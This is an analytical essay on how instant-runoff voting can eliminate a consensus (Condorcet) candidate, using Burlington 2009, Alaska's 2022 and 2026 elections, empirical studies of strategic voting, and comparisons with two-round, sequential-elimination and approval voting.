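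Kiss could also have lost by winning over more of Wright's supporters. Suppose 450 voters who ranked only Wright, and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second, had put Kiss first. Wright would have fallen to 2,547 votes, seven behind Montroll, and been eliminated instead of Montroll. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss in the final round by 4,067 to 3,927.

Burlington's voters repealed instant runoff in 2010, amid dissatisfaction with this result, and brought it back for city council elections in 2021.

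### Alaska's special election in August 2022

Mary Peltola's victory over the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich came in Alaska's first instant-runoff election, which filled the seat left vacant by the death of Don Young, also a Republican. Palin was a former vice-presidential candidate. A fourth candidate, the independent Al Gross, had withdrawn. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates. (Their totals differ by a few ballots from those in their later article, because the two treat some irregular ballots differently.)

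| First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 Begich; 4,645 Palin; 23,747 neither | 75,799 (40.2%) |
| Palin | 34,049 Begich; 3,652 Peltola; 21,272 neither | 58,973 (31.3%) |
| Begich | 27,053 Palin; 15,467 Peltola; 11,290 neither | 53,810 (28.5%) |

Begich went out first. Only half of his supporters had ranked Palin second, and Peltola won the final round by 91,266 to 86,026.

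Begich would have beaten Peltola 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin 101,217 to 63,618 head-to-head. He was the first or second choice on 72% of ballots, compared with 50% for Peltola and 48% for Palin. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) also describes him as more broadly acceptable than either rival. He was eliminated because he had 5,163 fewer first-choice votes than Palin.

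Graham-Squire and McCune explain the result by the Republicans' unusual position. Most Alaskans seem to have preferred a Republican, but most also preferred not to elect Palin. As in Burlington, a candidate who would have lost to either opponent one-on-one changed the winner by running. Begich would have won if Palin had stayed out.

The case for Begich is open to dispute. Peltola led him by almost 22,000 first choices, and Graham-Squire and McCune expect that her supporters would have protested if he had taken the seat. His margin over her was about 5% of the votes in their head-to-head comparison, much smaller than his margin over Palin.

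The three ran again in November, along with a fourth candidate who received less than 2%. Palin again had more first choices than Begich, by about 5,000. But Peltola had gained enough support, probably because turnout was higher, to become the Condorcet winner, and she won. The same candidates can therefore run again without another center squeeze.

### How often ballot records show a center squeeze

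Burlington and Alaska are famous partly because such cases are rare. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examined 538 American ranked elections, 510 for public office between 2004 and 2024 and 28 for offices in the American Psychological Association. Of these, 536 had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff failed to elect that candidate in two, Burlington and Alaska, or about 0.4%.

The two elections without a Condorcet winner were a Minneapolis city council race in 2021 and an Oakland school board race in 2022. In head-to-head comparisons in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

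Other collections give somewhat different rates. Calia and colleagues found that instant runoff elected someone other than the Condorcet winner in about eight of their 521 elections, or 1.6%. Their collection includes elections in trade unions and similar organizations, and some from Ireland and Scotland. McCune and Wilson identify another American center squeeze in a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah, but that election filled more than one seat.

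Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish local elections (98.7%) and in all 328 of their Australian elections. (Foley and Maskin found one New South Wales election without a Condorcet winner, so the two studies must have used different elections or treated the ballots differently.) These figures don't measure how often instant runoff elected the Condorcet winner. Most of the Scottish elections filled three or four seats under the single transferable vote, a related rule, so they had no single winner to compare. McCune and Wilson identify at least one center squeeze in Australia, the 2021 race for mayor of Hunters Hill, in Sydney.

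*Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, a broader study by the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, covered about 2,000 political elections from all three countries. It found that instant runoff and Condorcet methods agreed "an overwhelming amount of the time".

However, ballot records can fail to show a center squeeze because many voters don't rank every candidate. In 430 sets of ballots that Calia and colleagues examined, an average of 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate. If all voters did that, every voting method would pick the same winner.

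The 40–22–38 election shows how this could hide B's defeat. Suppose a share s of each group ranks only its favorite. B then beats A on the ballots only if

22 + 38(1 − s) > 40,

which requires s to be below about 53%. If 60% of voters rank only one candidate, A beats B by 40 to 37.2 and also beats C. A then looks like the Condorcet winner, and instant runoff seems to have worked perfectly. Incomplete ballots also narrow the gap between instant runoff and Condorcet rules in McCune and colleagues' simulations. Some people who rank only one candidate may truly not care which of the others wins, though, so not every missing ranking hides a preference.

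### Does the low rate hide a higher risk in close races?

The 0.4% figure includes many elections in which a center squeeze was impossible or very unlikely. A candidate with a majority of first choices is always the Condorcet winner and always wins under instant runoff. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* leaves out elections decided this way and covers 182 races that went beyond the first round, 181 of which had a Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner lost in the same two races, so the rate rises to 1.1%.

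Many of those 181 races still had only two strong candidates. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) uses data from hundreds of ranked elections in the United States and Scotland and suggests that runners-up tend to be much stronger than third-placed candidates. If the last three candidates have 48%, 40% and 12% of the vote, the third could be the Condorcet winner only if nearly all of each rival's supporters who ranked a second choice preferred her to the other rival. The risk of eliminating a consensus candidate mainly affects close three-way races, so it will look small in any collection of elections with few of them.

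The same database has detailed ballots for five races in which about five percentage points or less separated second and third place when three candidates remained. The table shows the standings of those three and how the third-place candidate would have done head-to-head.

| Election | First | Second | Third | Third candidate head-to-head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Wright 37.3% | Kiss 33.8% | Montroll 28.9% | Beats both |
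| Alaska US House, August 2022 | Peltola 40.2% | Palin 31.3% | Begich 28.5% | Beats both |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Arab 36.3% | Worlobah 32.3% | Gordon 31.4% | Beats Worlobah, loses to Arab |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | Engardio 38.5% | Melgar 31.8% | Nguyen 29.6% | Loses to both |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | Bunney 41.2% | McCarthy 32.0% | Goings 26.9% | Beats Bunney, loses to McCarthy |

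Two of the five elections are center squeezes, but 40% is far too high an estimate of how often they happen. Graham-Squire and McCune printed these ballots to illustrate failures and paradoxes, so close races in which nothing odd happened are missing. A close third place isn't enough to cause a center squeeze. In San Francisco and Pierce County, the Condorcet winner won even though the third candidate had more than a quarter of the votes.

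The published totals don't show how many of the 181 races were close three-way contests, so the failure rate among those contests depends on an assumption. The two failures are about 4% of the close races if one in four was close, and about 11% if one in ten was.

Where the races took place also matters for estimating the risk. Of the 182 races, 120 were in New York City, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland. Democrats dominate all four cities, and many of the contests were primaries or officially nonpartisan, so few pitted a candidate in the middle against strong candidates from two hostile parties. Opposing parties more often compete in the same ranked election in Alaska, Maine, Burlington and Pierce County, which held 30 of the races, including both center squeezes.

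Two failures in 30 races is a rate of about 7%, but this estimate is very uncertain. If the races were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Some of the races were party primaries or had no strong candidate in the middle, so the rate in genuine three-way contests would be higher. But these places drew attention because of the two failures, which biases the estimate upward.

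*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) offers some reassurance about the order in which instant runoff eliminates candidates. For 106 single-winner races in New York City in 2021 and Alaska in 2024, it calculated how many extra ballots each losing candidate would have needed to win. In 104 of those races, among candidates within reach of victory, those eliminated earlier would have needed more extra ballots.

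But an election can pass this test and still have a center squeeze. Burlington's election passes because Montroll, who went out before Wright, needed 429 extra ballots to win, while Wright needed only 251. Alaska's August election fails because Begich went out first even though he needed 5,164 extra ballots and Palin needed 5,241. These different results have little to do with how badly instant runoff treated the Condorcet winner. Montroll beat the eventual winner by about 8% of the votes in their head-to-head comparison, a larger margin than Begich's.

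## What fear of the other party does under instant runoff

Montroll and Begich were eliminated early, but voters whose last choice won could have saved either of them. When three candidates remained in Burlington, 1,513 ballots ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss last. If 372 of those voters had ranked Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated instead, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss. Voters who liked Wright best and dreaded Kiss had good reason to rank Montroll first.

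Under plurality, a voter who fears one candidate looks for the rival who seems most likely to finish close to that candidate, and she may have only a poll of first choices to guide her. Under instant runoff, she needs a rival who can beat the feared candidate in the final round. A Condorcet winner can always do that, so fear often helps the consensus candidate.

### Compromising for the candidate in the middle

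In the 40–22–38 electorate, C's 38 supporters get A, their last choice, if everyone votes sincerely. If nine of them rank B first instead, B has 31 first choices to C's 29, so C is eliminated. C's ballots then transfer to B, who beats A by 60 to 40.

A's supporters want C to reach the final round, because A can beat C but not B. Suppose three of them rank C first. C now has 32 first choices to B's 31, so B is eliminated. But those three ballots also count for C in the final round. C gets 20 of B's ballots, including the nine from C's own supporters, and A gets 11. C wins by 52 to 48, which is the worst result for the three who switched.

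| Ballots | A | B | C | Out first | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sincere | 40 | 22 | 38 | B | A beats C, 51–49 |
| Nine C voters put B first | 40 | 31 | 29 | C | B beats A, 60–40 |
| Three A voters then put C first | 37 | 31 | 32 | B | C beats A, 52–48 |

The countermove fails because A leads C by only two votes, so moving even one ballot from A to C produces a tie. It could succeed if A had a larger lead. For example, if all 22 of B's original supporters preferred A to C, the same three switches would eliminate B, and A would beat C by 59 to 41. C's supporters could respond by moving one more voter to B. If 29 of them moved to B in total, she would have 51 first choices, a majority, and A's supporters could not stop her from winning.

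Fear makes the compromise more attractive and the countermove less attractive. Suppose C's supporters give C 10 points, B 6 and A 0, and nine of them can make B win by moving together. They should do so unless they think C has more than a 60% chance of beating A in the final. If they fear A enough to value A's victory at −10, that threshold rises to 80%. If A's supporters give A 10 points, B 6 and C 0, they should try the countermove only if they think A would then have more than a 60% chance of beating C, or more than 80% if they value C's victory at −10.

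Under instant runoff, B is the safe choice for both sides. Fear discouraged a bloc of voters from returning to B under plurality because they would have been gambling on what another bloc did.

The main obstacle is that C's supporters have to rally behind the candidate in last place. A poll of first choices shows B at 22%, and people used to plurality will conclude that she can't win. They would need a head-to-head poll to learn that B would beat A and that C probably would not.

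### Why B's own supporters can safely return to her

B is much stronger in the electorate where 60 of the 100 voters like her best. Of those 60, 36 rank A second and 24 rank C second. The other 40 voters all rank B second, with 15 ranking A first and 25 ranking C first. B loses under plurality if her supporters think only A and C can win.

Suppose that after a change to instant runoff, the 60 still rank A or C first and B second out of habit. A has 51 first choices and wins immediately, while B has none. If three of the B-then-A voters put B back on top, they would make C the winner under plurality. Under instant runoff, B is eliminated with three votes, those ballots transfer to A, and A still beats C by 51 to 49.

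B's ballots keep passing back to A until B has more first choices than one of the other candidates. If 26 of the 36 B-then-A voters return to ranking B first, the count is 25 for A, 26 for B and 49 for C. A is eliminated, her ballots pass to B, and B beats C by 51 to 49.

Unlike under plurality, these 26 voters don't need help from the other camp. The B-then-C voters can't elect B by themselves under instant runoff, because A keeps her 51 votes. But they need only two B-then-A voters to join them, and they lose nothing by trying, since A, their last choice, is already winning.

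The race between A and C is still an equilibrium in the narrow sense that no single voter can change the result. But a voter loses nothing by ranking B first, and each one who does shows everyone else, in the published count, that B has supporters.

This reasoning holds only if there are just three candidates, voters rank all of them, and B would beat either rival in the final. With a fourth candidate, D, a voter who saves B from elimination might knock out A instead. B could then be eliminated in the next round, leaving a final between C and D that A would have won.

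### How fear can still defeat B

Under instant runoff, voters have a lesser-evil reason to abandon their favorite if she might reach the final round and lose to a feared candidate whom someone else could have beaten. Palin was in this position in August 2022. A Condorcet winner is never in this position in a three-candidate race with complete rankings, but her supporters may think she is.

Suppose the voters who like B best and A second believe that A would beat C but doubt that B would. If they rank B first, B may outlast A and then lose to C. As a bloc, they face the same payoffs as under plurality, so they should return to B only if they are more than about 89% sure that B would beat C, or 95% sure if C's victory is worth −10 to them.

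Under plurality, though, they had to be sure that the B-then-C voters would join them, while under instant runoff they only have to be sure that B would win the final round, which is easier for a pollster to measure. They could still reasonably doubt it, because B would beat C by 75 to 25 if everyone ranked sincerely, but by only 51 to 49 if the B-then-C voters kept putting C first.

If the two camps desert B at the same rate, she loses under plurality when about 42% have left and under instant runoff when about 47% have, which is a small improvement. The difference is much larger if only the B-then-A voters desert her. B loses under plurality once 23 of the 36 vote for A, but under instant runoff she still wins after 34 have ranked A first, because C is eliminated and C's ballots transfer to B. Instant runoff's greatest advantage, though, is that well-informed supporters have no reason to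 desert B.

Ballots that rank only one candidate bring back the dangers of plurality. If the three B-then-A voters who return to B rank nobody else, their ballots stop counting when she is eliminated, and C beats A by 49 to 48. If 26 return, B reaches the final round, but she then needs at least 24 of the 25 voters who still put A first to have ranked her above C. In the 40–22–38 electorate, after nine of C's supporters have compromised by ranking B first, B needs at least 10 of the other 29 to have ranked her second.

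Hostility between parties could make voters either less or more likely to leave B off their ballots. A voter who fears A has a strong reason to rank B above A. But if she regards everyone outside her own party as an opponent, she may rank only her own party's candidates, and then her fear of A doesn't help B.

### How much voters can gain from strategy

Eggers and Nowacki (2024), in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, compared plurality and instant runoff using the preferences of about 220,000 voters from 160 election surveys. For each voter, they calculated how much she could expect to gain by casting her best ballot instead of always voting sincerely. They repeated this under different assumptions about how accurately voters could predict the result and how many others voted strategically.

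When voters could predict the result fairly precisely and few others voted strategically, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times as large under plurality as under instant runoff. The gap grew when voters were less certain of the result and strategic voting was more common. The main conclusions also held when Eggers and Nowacki allowed the voting rule to affect people's preferences or the number of parties.

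However, when beliefs were precise and everyone else voted sincerely, a larger share of voters could gain from voting strategically under instant runoff than under plurality, though they gained less on average. Eggers and Nowacki describe a voter whose favorite and second choice are equally likely to reach the final. Only her second choice, perhaps a centrist, could beat the candidate she likes least there. She may do better to rank the centrist first, as C's supporters do by moving to B.

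These opportunities tended to disappear when other people also voted strategically. In the 40–22–38 electorate, for example, once nine of C's supporters have moved to B, a tenth supporter has nothing to gain by following. Under plurality with public polls, by contrast, each supporter who deserts a candidate gives the others more reason to do the same.

*The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election* (Baltz 2025) is less favorable to instant runoff. It derives a formula for the chance that one ballot changes the winner, with any number of candidates, and applies it to simulated electorates. The chances were similar under instant runoff and plurality, which suggests that voters may have similar opportunities to cast a decisive strategic vote.

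The two results are compatible because a ballot can be both decisive and sincere. Eggers and Nowacki measured what voters gain by departing from their true rankings, which bears more directly on whether fear should make someone abandon a favorite. They also used real voters' preferences, while Baltz used simplified electorates as an illustration.

Baltz's work does show how hard it can be to plan a strategic vote. In an invented Alaska election, Begich and a minor candidate, Chris Bye, tie for last with 30,000 votes each, behind Palin with 60,000 and Peltola with 120,000. Bye loses any tie and Palin wins any tie, so Bye is eliminated first, then Begich, and Palin beats Peltola on a tie-break. Adding one ballot for Bye that doesn't rank Peltola makes Peltola win. Begich is now eliminated first, and his ballots pass to Bye, who then leads Palin by one vote. Palin is eliminated next, and her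 ballots elect Peltola.

### Swapping the top two in the laboratory

Groups that campaign for ranked ballots, such as FairVote in the United States, argue that voters can rank the candidates sincerely and stop worrying about who can win. *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024) tested whether people do this. Each of the 104 participants, in Quebec City and Montreal, voted in a group with three computerized voters. Participants saw the computer ballots before casting their own, so they didn't have to guess how the others would vote.

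A participant could earn $40 if A won, $30 if B won, $20 if C won and, in elections with a fourth candidate, $10 if D won. She had to rank every candidate. In one election, the three computer voters' ballots were B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. A sincere ballot (A, B, C) was worth $22.50 on average because C usually won. Putting B first raised that to $25 by giving B an even chance against C. In another election, one computer voter ranked B, A, C and two ranked C, A, B. A sincere ballot was worth $27.50 on average, and swapping A and B reduced that to $25.

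On their first attempts under instant runoff, participants swapped their top two candidates on 38.5% of ballots and ranked everyone sincerely on only 20.0%. On 35.4% of ballots, they voted in a way that maximized their expected earnings. This last group overlaps with the other two because swapping or voting sincerely was sometimes the best choice. The table shows the six situations in the experiment.

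| Best strategy | Candidates | Swapped top two | Ranked sincerely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put B first | 3 | 39.4% | 18.3% |
| Put B first | 4 | 46.2% | 9.6% |
| Put B first | 4 | 17.3% | 19.2% |
| Put A first, then B | 3 | 56.7% | 25.0% |
| Put A first, then B | 3 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| Put A first, then B | 4 | 35.6% | 26.0% |

Participants swapped their top two candidates on an average of 34% of ballots when putting B first was best, and 43% when it was a mistake. So most of them were probably not working out the elimination rounds. Dellis and Kröger think participants were using a rule of thumb, similar to what a sensible voter does under plurality when her favorite is trailing.

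Practice hardly helped. When participants faced the same situation again right away, they changed 47% of their ballots, but the share of best ballots rose only to 38.8%, an increase that could be due to chance. They did better under the Borda count, a simpler rule that gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below her. They cast a best ballot 49.2% of the time under that rule and swapped their top two candidates 28.0% of the time.

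If real voters have the same habit, it would help any candidate whom most people rank second. In both the 40–22–38 electorate and the one where B starts with 60 first choices, everyone who doesn't rank B first ranks her second. Suppose 38.5% of every group swapped their top two. In the first electorate, B would lose about eight first choices and gain about 30, giving her 44, and she would win. In the second, she would fall to about 52 and still win in the first round.

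The experiment is stronger evidence that people misjudge instant runoff than that they will elect consensus candidates by accident. The participants had no parties to love or hate, and with only four voters, ties were far more common than in a public election. They also had to rank every candidate, while many real voters leave some unranked.

### Alaska's Republicans after August 2022

*Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) cites Alaska's first instant-runoff election, in August 2022, as evidence against the hope that the rule will reduce extremism and polarization. The election showed Republicans who wanted to defeat Peltola that Palin's supporters should rank Begich first, because he was the stronger candidate against Peltola. Palin instead publicly called on Begich to withdraw. He had fewer first choices than Palin, so he looked like the one splitting the vote.

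Palin and Begich both stayed in the race, and their party urged its voters to "rank the red", meaning all the Republicans. In November, Palin again had more first choices than Begich, so there is little sign that her supporters compromised in large numbers. By then compromising would probably have failed anyway, because Peltola had become the Condorcet winner.

In 2024, Republicans avoided the problem because one of their candidates withdrew. Alaska's primary puts all the candidates on one ballot and sends the top four to the general election. Nancy Dahlstrom, the Republican lieutenant governor, finished third behind Peltola and Begich and then left the race. Begich, now the only major Republican, narrowly beat Peltola in November.

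Ranked ballots reduce a party's fear of splitting the vote only to the extent that it expects its voters to use the rankings. Republicans would have had less reason to want one of their candidates out of the race if they had trusted their voters to rank both. But only half of Begich's ballots had passed to Palin in August 2022, so the party had reason to be cautious.

### Party slogans and single-candidate ballots in 2026

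Three Republicans ran for governor of Alaska in 2026 against one Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins. Two of the Republicans, Treg Taylor and Dave Bronson, told voters to rank "1-2-3, not JKT", according to FairVote's *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang 2026). Among voters whose favorite was a Republican, more than 67% went on to rank someone second, compared with 25% of Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters. Huang credits the Republican message with much of this, though Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters also had less reason to rank anyone else, since he was a front-runner and the only Democrat.

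The slogan appealed to fear of the other party, but voters could follow it without giving up their favorite. A Bronson supporter could rank him first and still help whichever Republican reached the final round. The slogan didn't change the result, because Kreiss-Tomkins won 51.0% of first choices. In FairVote's unofficial count of the full rankings, he would have beaten the last remaining Republican, Bernadette Wilson, by 57.4% to 42.6%.

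A slogan like this could hurt a consensus candidate from outside the party. If A's and C's parties both told their supporters to rank only their own side, B would lose many of the second choices that make her the Condorcet winner. But some voters would ignore the advice. About 7% of Taylor's and Bronson's supporters ranked Kreiss-Tomkins above Wilson.

Single-candidate ballots mattered more in the US House race, where nobody had a majority of first choices. Begich led the independent Bill Hill by 47.5% to 41.7% in first choices and won the final round by 51.35% to 48.65%. Among voters who put a minor candidate or a write-in first, 43% ranked nobody else. Of the ballots that ranked the Democrat Eric Hafner first, 45% passed to Hill and 6% to Begich, so about half counted for neither finalist.

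If the Hafner ballots that counted for neither finalist had split in the same proportions as the other Hafner ballots, Hill would have roughly erased Begich's lead. This is only an estimate from rounded figures, and the people who stopped ranking may have cared less about who won. Huang reports that Alaskans who rank only one candidate say they like only that candidate. But a voter can dislike both finalists and still fear one of them more, and if she ranked neither, she gave up her chance to vote against him.

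### The two Dan Sullivans

In Alaska's 2026 US Senate race, Republicans worried about a candidate who shared their incumbent's name. Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., a retired teacher, filed to run against Senator Dan Sullivan two days after joining the Republican Party. The state's elections director concluded that he meant to confuse voters and removed him from the ballot, but the courts reversed her decision (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). The ballot identified the senator as a Republican and the incumbent, and gave the teacher no party label.

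The New York Times reported that people working with Peltola's campaign were involved in an effort to recruit the teacher. The campaign denied recruiting him, and he said the decision to run was his own. State and federal investigations were still open in late November, and nobody had been charged.

Oberstaedt (2026), in another FairVote article, *Dan Sullivan faces Dan Sullivan for Alaska Senate seat*, argued that ranked ballots would deal with the threat of a spoiler. They do for voters who know which Sullivan is which, because those voters can rank one first and the other second, but not for someone who mistakes the teacher for the senator and ranks only him.

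The second Sullivan didn't affect the result. Hanson's *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes* gives the certified totals as 144,583 for Peltola, 132,022 for the senator and 4,767 for the teacher. Peltola had 50.1% of first choices, so there were no elimination rounds. Gooding (2026) points out in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* that she would have won even if every vote for the teacher had gone to the senator.

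In FairVote's unofficial count of the rankings, 34% of the teacher's ballots would have gone to Peltola and 23% to the senator. The other 43% ranked neither. Most of the teacher's supporters with a preference between the two main candidates therefore preferred Peltola, which would be unexpected if they had all meant to vote for the senator. Some of the 43% may have been confused, but they numbered only about 2,000.

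Peltola and Kreiss-Tomkins each had a majority of first choices, so each was the Condorcet winner on the ballots as cast. The ballots don't show how many voters ranked them first as a compromise.

On the same day, Alaskans voted by 54% to 46% to keep their election system. The repeal measure had come mainly from Republicans (Stone 2026, *Early results show Alaskans narrowly rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting*). Alaskans were not voting on ranked ballots alone, because the measure would also have ended the top-four primary and a rule requiring the disclosure of large political donations. A repeal attempt in 2024 had also failed, by a narrow margin (Lopez 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). Burlington's voters, by contrast, repealed instant runoff the year after it eliminated Montroll.

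## Whether other voting rules let the consensus candidate win

A consensus candidate can lose under plurality because frightened voters desert her, and under instant runoff because few voters rank her first, even if nobody is frightened. Two-round, approval and Condorcet voting each change what a frightened voter can do with a ballot. How much this helps depends on why the consensus candidate was losing. In one of the 100-voter electorates, 60 voters like B best, but 36 of them dread C and 24 dread A. In the 40–22–38 electorate, only 22 voters like B best, and she is everyone else's second choice.

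### Deserting a candidate in the first of two rounds

France elects its president by two-round voting. A candidate who gets a majority in the first round wins outright. Otherwise, the top two candidates compete in a second round.

Suppose B's 60 supporters think that only A and C can win. Then 36 of them vote for A and 24 for C, and A wins in the first round by 51 to 49, as under plurality. But switching back to B is less risky than under plurality. If three of the 36 vote for B instead, nobody has a majority, and those three can still help A win the second round by 51 to 49. If 26 of them vote for B, C has 49 votes, B has 26 and A has 25. B then beats C by 75 to 25, because the 24 supporters of B who voted for C in the first round can now vote for B.

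The remaining danger is that C might win the second round if turnout changes or a scandal hits A. Suppose ten of the 36 think C would have a 2% chance against A in a second round and no chance against B. B reaches that round only if 16 others join them. If they value B at 9 points, A at 8 and C at 0, they should return to B if they think the chance of the others joining is above about 12%. If they value C at −10, the threshold rises to about 21%. The corresponding figures for a bloc under plurality were 89% and 95%, so fear still hurts B, but much less.

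Bouton and Castanheira (2008) show in *One Person, Many Votes* that even a small danger can keep individual voters from returning. In their model, a majority is split between A and B, and a minority backs C. If nearly everyone in the majority is voting for A, one more vote for B has almost no chance of putting her in the second round, while one more vote for A might prevent a second round that C could win. Both chances are tiny in a large electorate, but a vote share of only 6.7% for C is enough to make deserting B the better choice.

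Two-round voting does not help a consensus candidate who has few first choices. With three candidates and sincere voters, it elects the same winner as instant runoff, so in the 40–22–38 electorate B finishes third and A beats C. Nine of C's supporters can make B win by voting for her in the first round, as they could under instant runoff. But two-round voting also lets A's supporters restore A's win. If three of them vote for C in the first round, the totals are 37 for A, 31 for B and 32 for C, and B is eliminated. The three then vote for A in the second round, and A beats C by 51 to 49. Under instant runoff, their ballots would still count for C in the final round, and C would win.

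### François Bayrou in 2007

The centrist François Bayrou came third in the first round of the French presidential election of 2007, with 18.6% of the vote. Nicolas Sarkozy, on the right, had 31.2%, and the Socialist Ségolène Royal had 25.9%. Sarkozy won the second round by 53% to 47%. Yet polls had shown Bayrou beating either of them head-to-head. If about one in seven of Royal's voters had chosen Bayrou, he would have taken her place in the second round and, if those polls were right, become president.

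In 2002 the left split its vote, and the Socialist Lionel Jospin narrowly missed the second round, which left a choice between Chirac and Le Pen. Fear of a repeat gave left-wing voters a reason to rally behind Royal, the left's strongest candidate. Their fear of Sarkozy, however, should have led them to Bayrou, who seemed more likely to beat him.

The result doesn't show how many people liked Bayrou best but voted for Royal. He may have lost because supporters deserted him or because too few people had him as their favorite. The head-to-head polls may also have overstated his support, since neither large party had yet campaigned against him alone. Even so, French voters had access to these polls, which voters elsewhere usually lack, and they weren't enough to get him into the second round.

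### Voting again after each elimination

Voters can protect a consensus candidate more easily if they return to the polls after every elimination. In *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2007) studied a rule called weakest link voting. Everyone votes for one candidate, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, and everyone votes again until one is left. They proved that if voters know one another's preferences and vote strategically, the Condorcet winner wins.

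The proof works backward from the final round. When two candidates remain, no voter can gain by voting for the one they like less, so a Condorcet winner who gets that far wins. Voters can foresee this when three candidates remain. In the 40–22–38 electorate, they know that B will win if she survives the first round and that A will win if she doesn't, so the first round is a choice between B and A. Sixty voters prefer B, including all 38 of C's supporters. Voting for B can't hurt them, because it either changes nothing or keeps her in. With 60 votes, B can't come last. The same reasoning then extends to four candidates, five, and so on.

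In one of Bag and colleagues' examples, the Condorcet winner is nobody's first choice. Strategic voters elect her, although sincere voters would eliminate her immediately.

Instant runoff also eliminates candidates one at a time, but voters fill in their whole ballot before they see any result. If everyone expects B to be eliminated first, ranking her second or third seems certain not to count, so voters have no reason to rank her sincerely in those places. Suppose nine of C's supporters rank B first, but the other 29 follow their party's advice and rank her last. C is eliminated, and A beats B by 69 to 31. If those 29 could vote again after C's elimination, they would vote for B to stop A.

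The theorem requires that each round eliminate only one candidate and that nobody win early by reaching a majority. Bag and colleagues show that the Condorcet winner can lose if either condition fails. French elections meet neither condition. When B has 60 supporters, she loses because A's 51 votes are a majority and end the election before anyone can reconsider.

With just three candidates, the theorem suggests the simple reform of holding a second round even if someone wins a majority in the first. But Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023) conjecture in *Voter Coordination in Elections* that a compulsory second round would make first-round voting unstable, because it resembles a rule for which they found that an equilibrium almost never exists. In their model, voters are unsure how many people of each kind will turn out, whereas Bag and colleagues assume that voters know everyone's preferences.

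Committee members are more likely to have that knowledge than voters in a national election. Conservative members of the British parliament have chosen the two finalists for party leader in roughly this way, eliminating one candidate per ballot. In 2001 and 2005, some candidates lost votes between rounds. Bag and colleagues take this as a sign of strategic voting, because sincere supporters would have had no reason to leave.

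### Approving both the favorite and the lesser evil

Under approval voting, each voter votes for as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Fargo, North Dakota, adopted it in 2018, and in 2020 St. Louis voters chose a version with a runoff.

Under approval voting, a voter who likes B best and fears C can approve both B and A. Suppose all 60 of B's supporters approve B and whichever rival they prefer, while everyone else approves only a favorite. B gets 60 approvals, A gets 51 and C gets 49. If B's supporters vote this way because they believe only A or C can win, their votes put B in the lead and make that belief false.

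C's supporters in the 40–22–38 electorate have a harder choice. Approving B as well as C helps them if A and B tie, but hurts them if B and C tie. If C is worth 10 points to them, B 6 and A 0, they should approve B when

6·p(AB) > 4·p(BC).

If A's victory is worth −10 to them, B's advantage over A grows from 6 to 16. They should then approve B unless a B–C tie is more than four times as likely as an A–B tie, up from one and a half times. Fear of A therefore makes them more willing to support the consensus candidate. If all 38 approve B, she has at least 60 approvals.

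Durand and colleagues prove that under approval voting, a Condorcet winner wins in at least one equilibrium of any large three-candidate election in which some voters hold each possible ranking. They also simulated 10,000 campaigns, each with random preferences and a random first poll. Some voters changed their ballots in response to each poll. When a Condorcet winner existed, she won 99.96% of the time under approval voting and 66.1% under plurality.

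The plurality figure mostly reflects the random first polls, which left the Condorcet winner out of the two-way race about a third of the time. Real first polls are usually somewhat related to voters' preferences, so plurality would probably do better in practice. But the simulations show that approval voters can recover from a misleading poll. Approval voting also still did better than plurality when half the voters ignored the polls and approved only their favorite.

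Laboratory experiments have found similar results. Durand and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which Karine Van der Straeten and others compared four voting rules, including approval voting and instant runoff, in electorates arranged from left to right. The centrist candidate, who was the Condorcet winner, usually won under approval voting but not under the other rules. Under instant runoff, participants tended to rank candidates sincerely, apparently because strategy was too complicated, and sincere rankings could keep the centrist from winning. Dellis and Kröger's participants often swapped their top two candidates under instant runoff, but they had seen all the other ballots first. In the Iowa experiments, the candidate whom a split majority disliked won less often under approval voting than under plurality.

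### When allies withhold approval

Approval voting creates a different problem for allied camps. Suppose 33 voters like A best and B second, 27 like B best and A second, and 40 approve only C.

| | B's camp approves A too | B's camp approves only B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's camp approves B too** | A and B tie with 60 | B wins with 60 |
| **A's camp approves only A** | A wins with 60 | C wins with 40 |

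Each camp would like to withhold its second approval while the other gives one, but if both withhold, C wins. Voting reformers call this the chicken dilemma, after the game in which two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The political scientist Jack Nagel calls it the Burr dilemma, because in 1800 electors from the same party produced a tie between Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr.

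Fear of C makes each camp more cautious about withholding approval from its ally's candidate. If the allied candidates are worth 9 and 8 points to a camp and C is worth 0, withholding makes sense only if the camp is more than 94% sure that its ally won't withhold too. If C's victory is worth −10, the camp must be more than 97% sure. But a camp known to be afraid is easier to exploit, because its ally can count on its approval.

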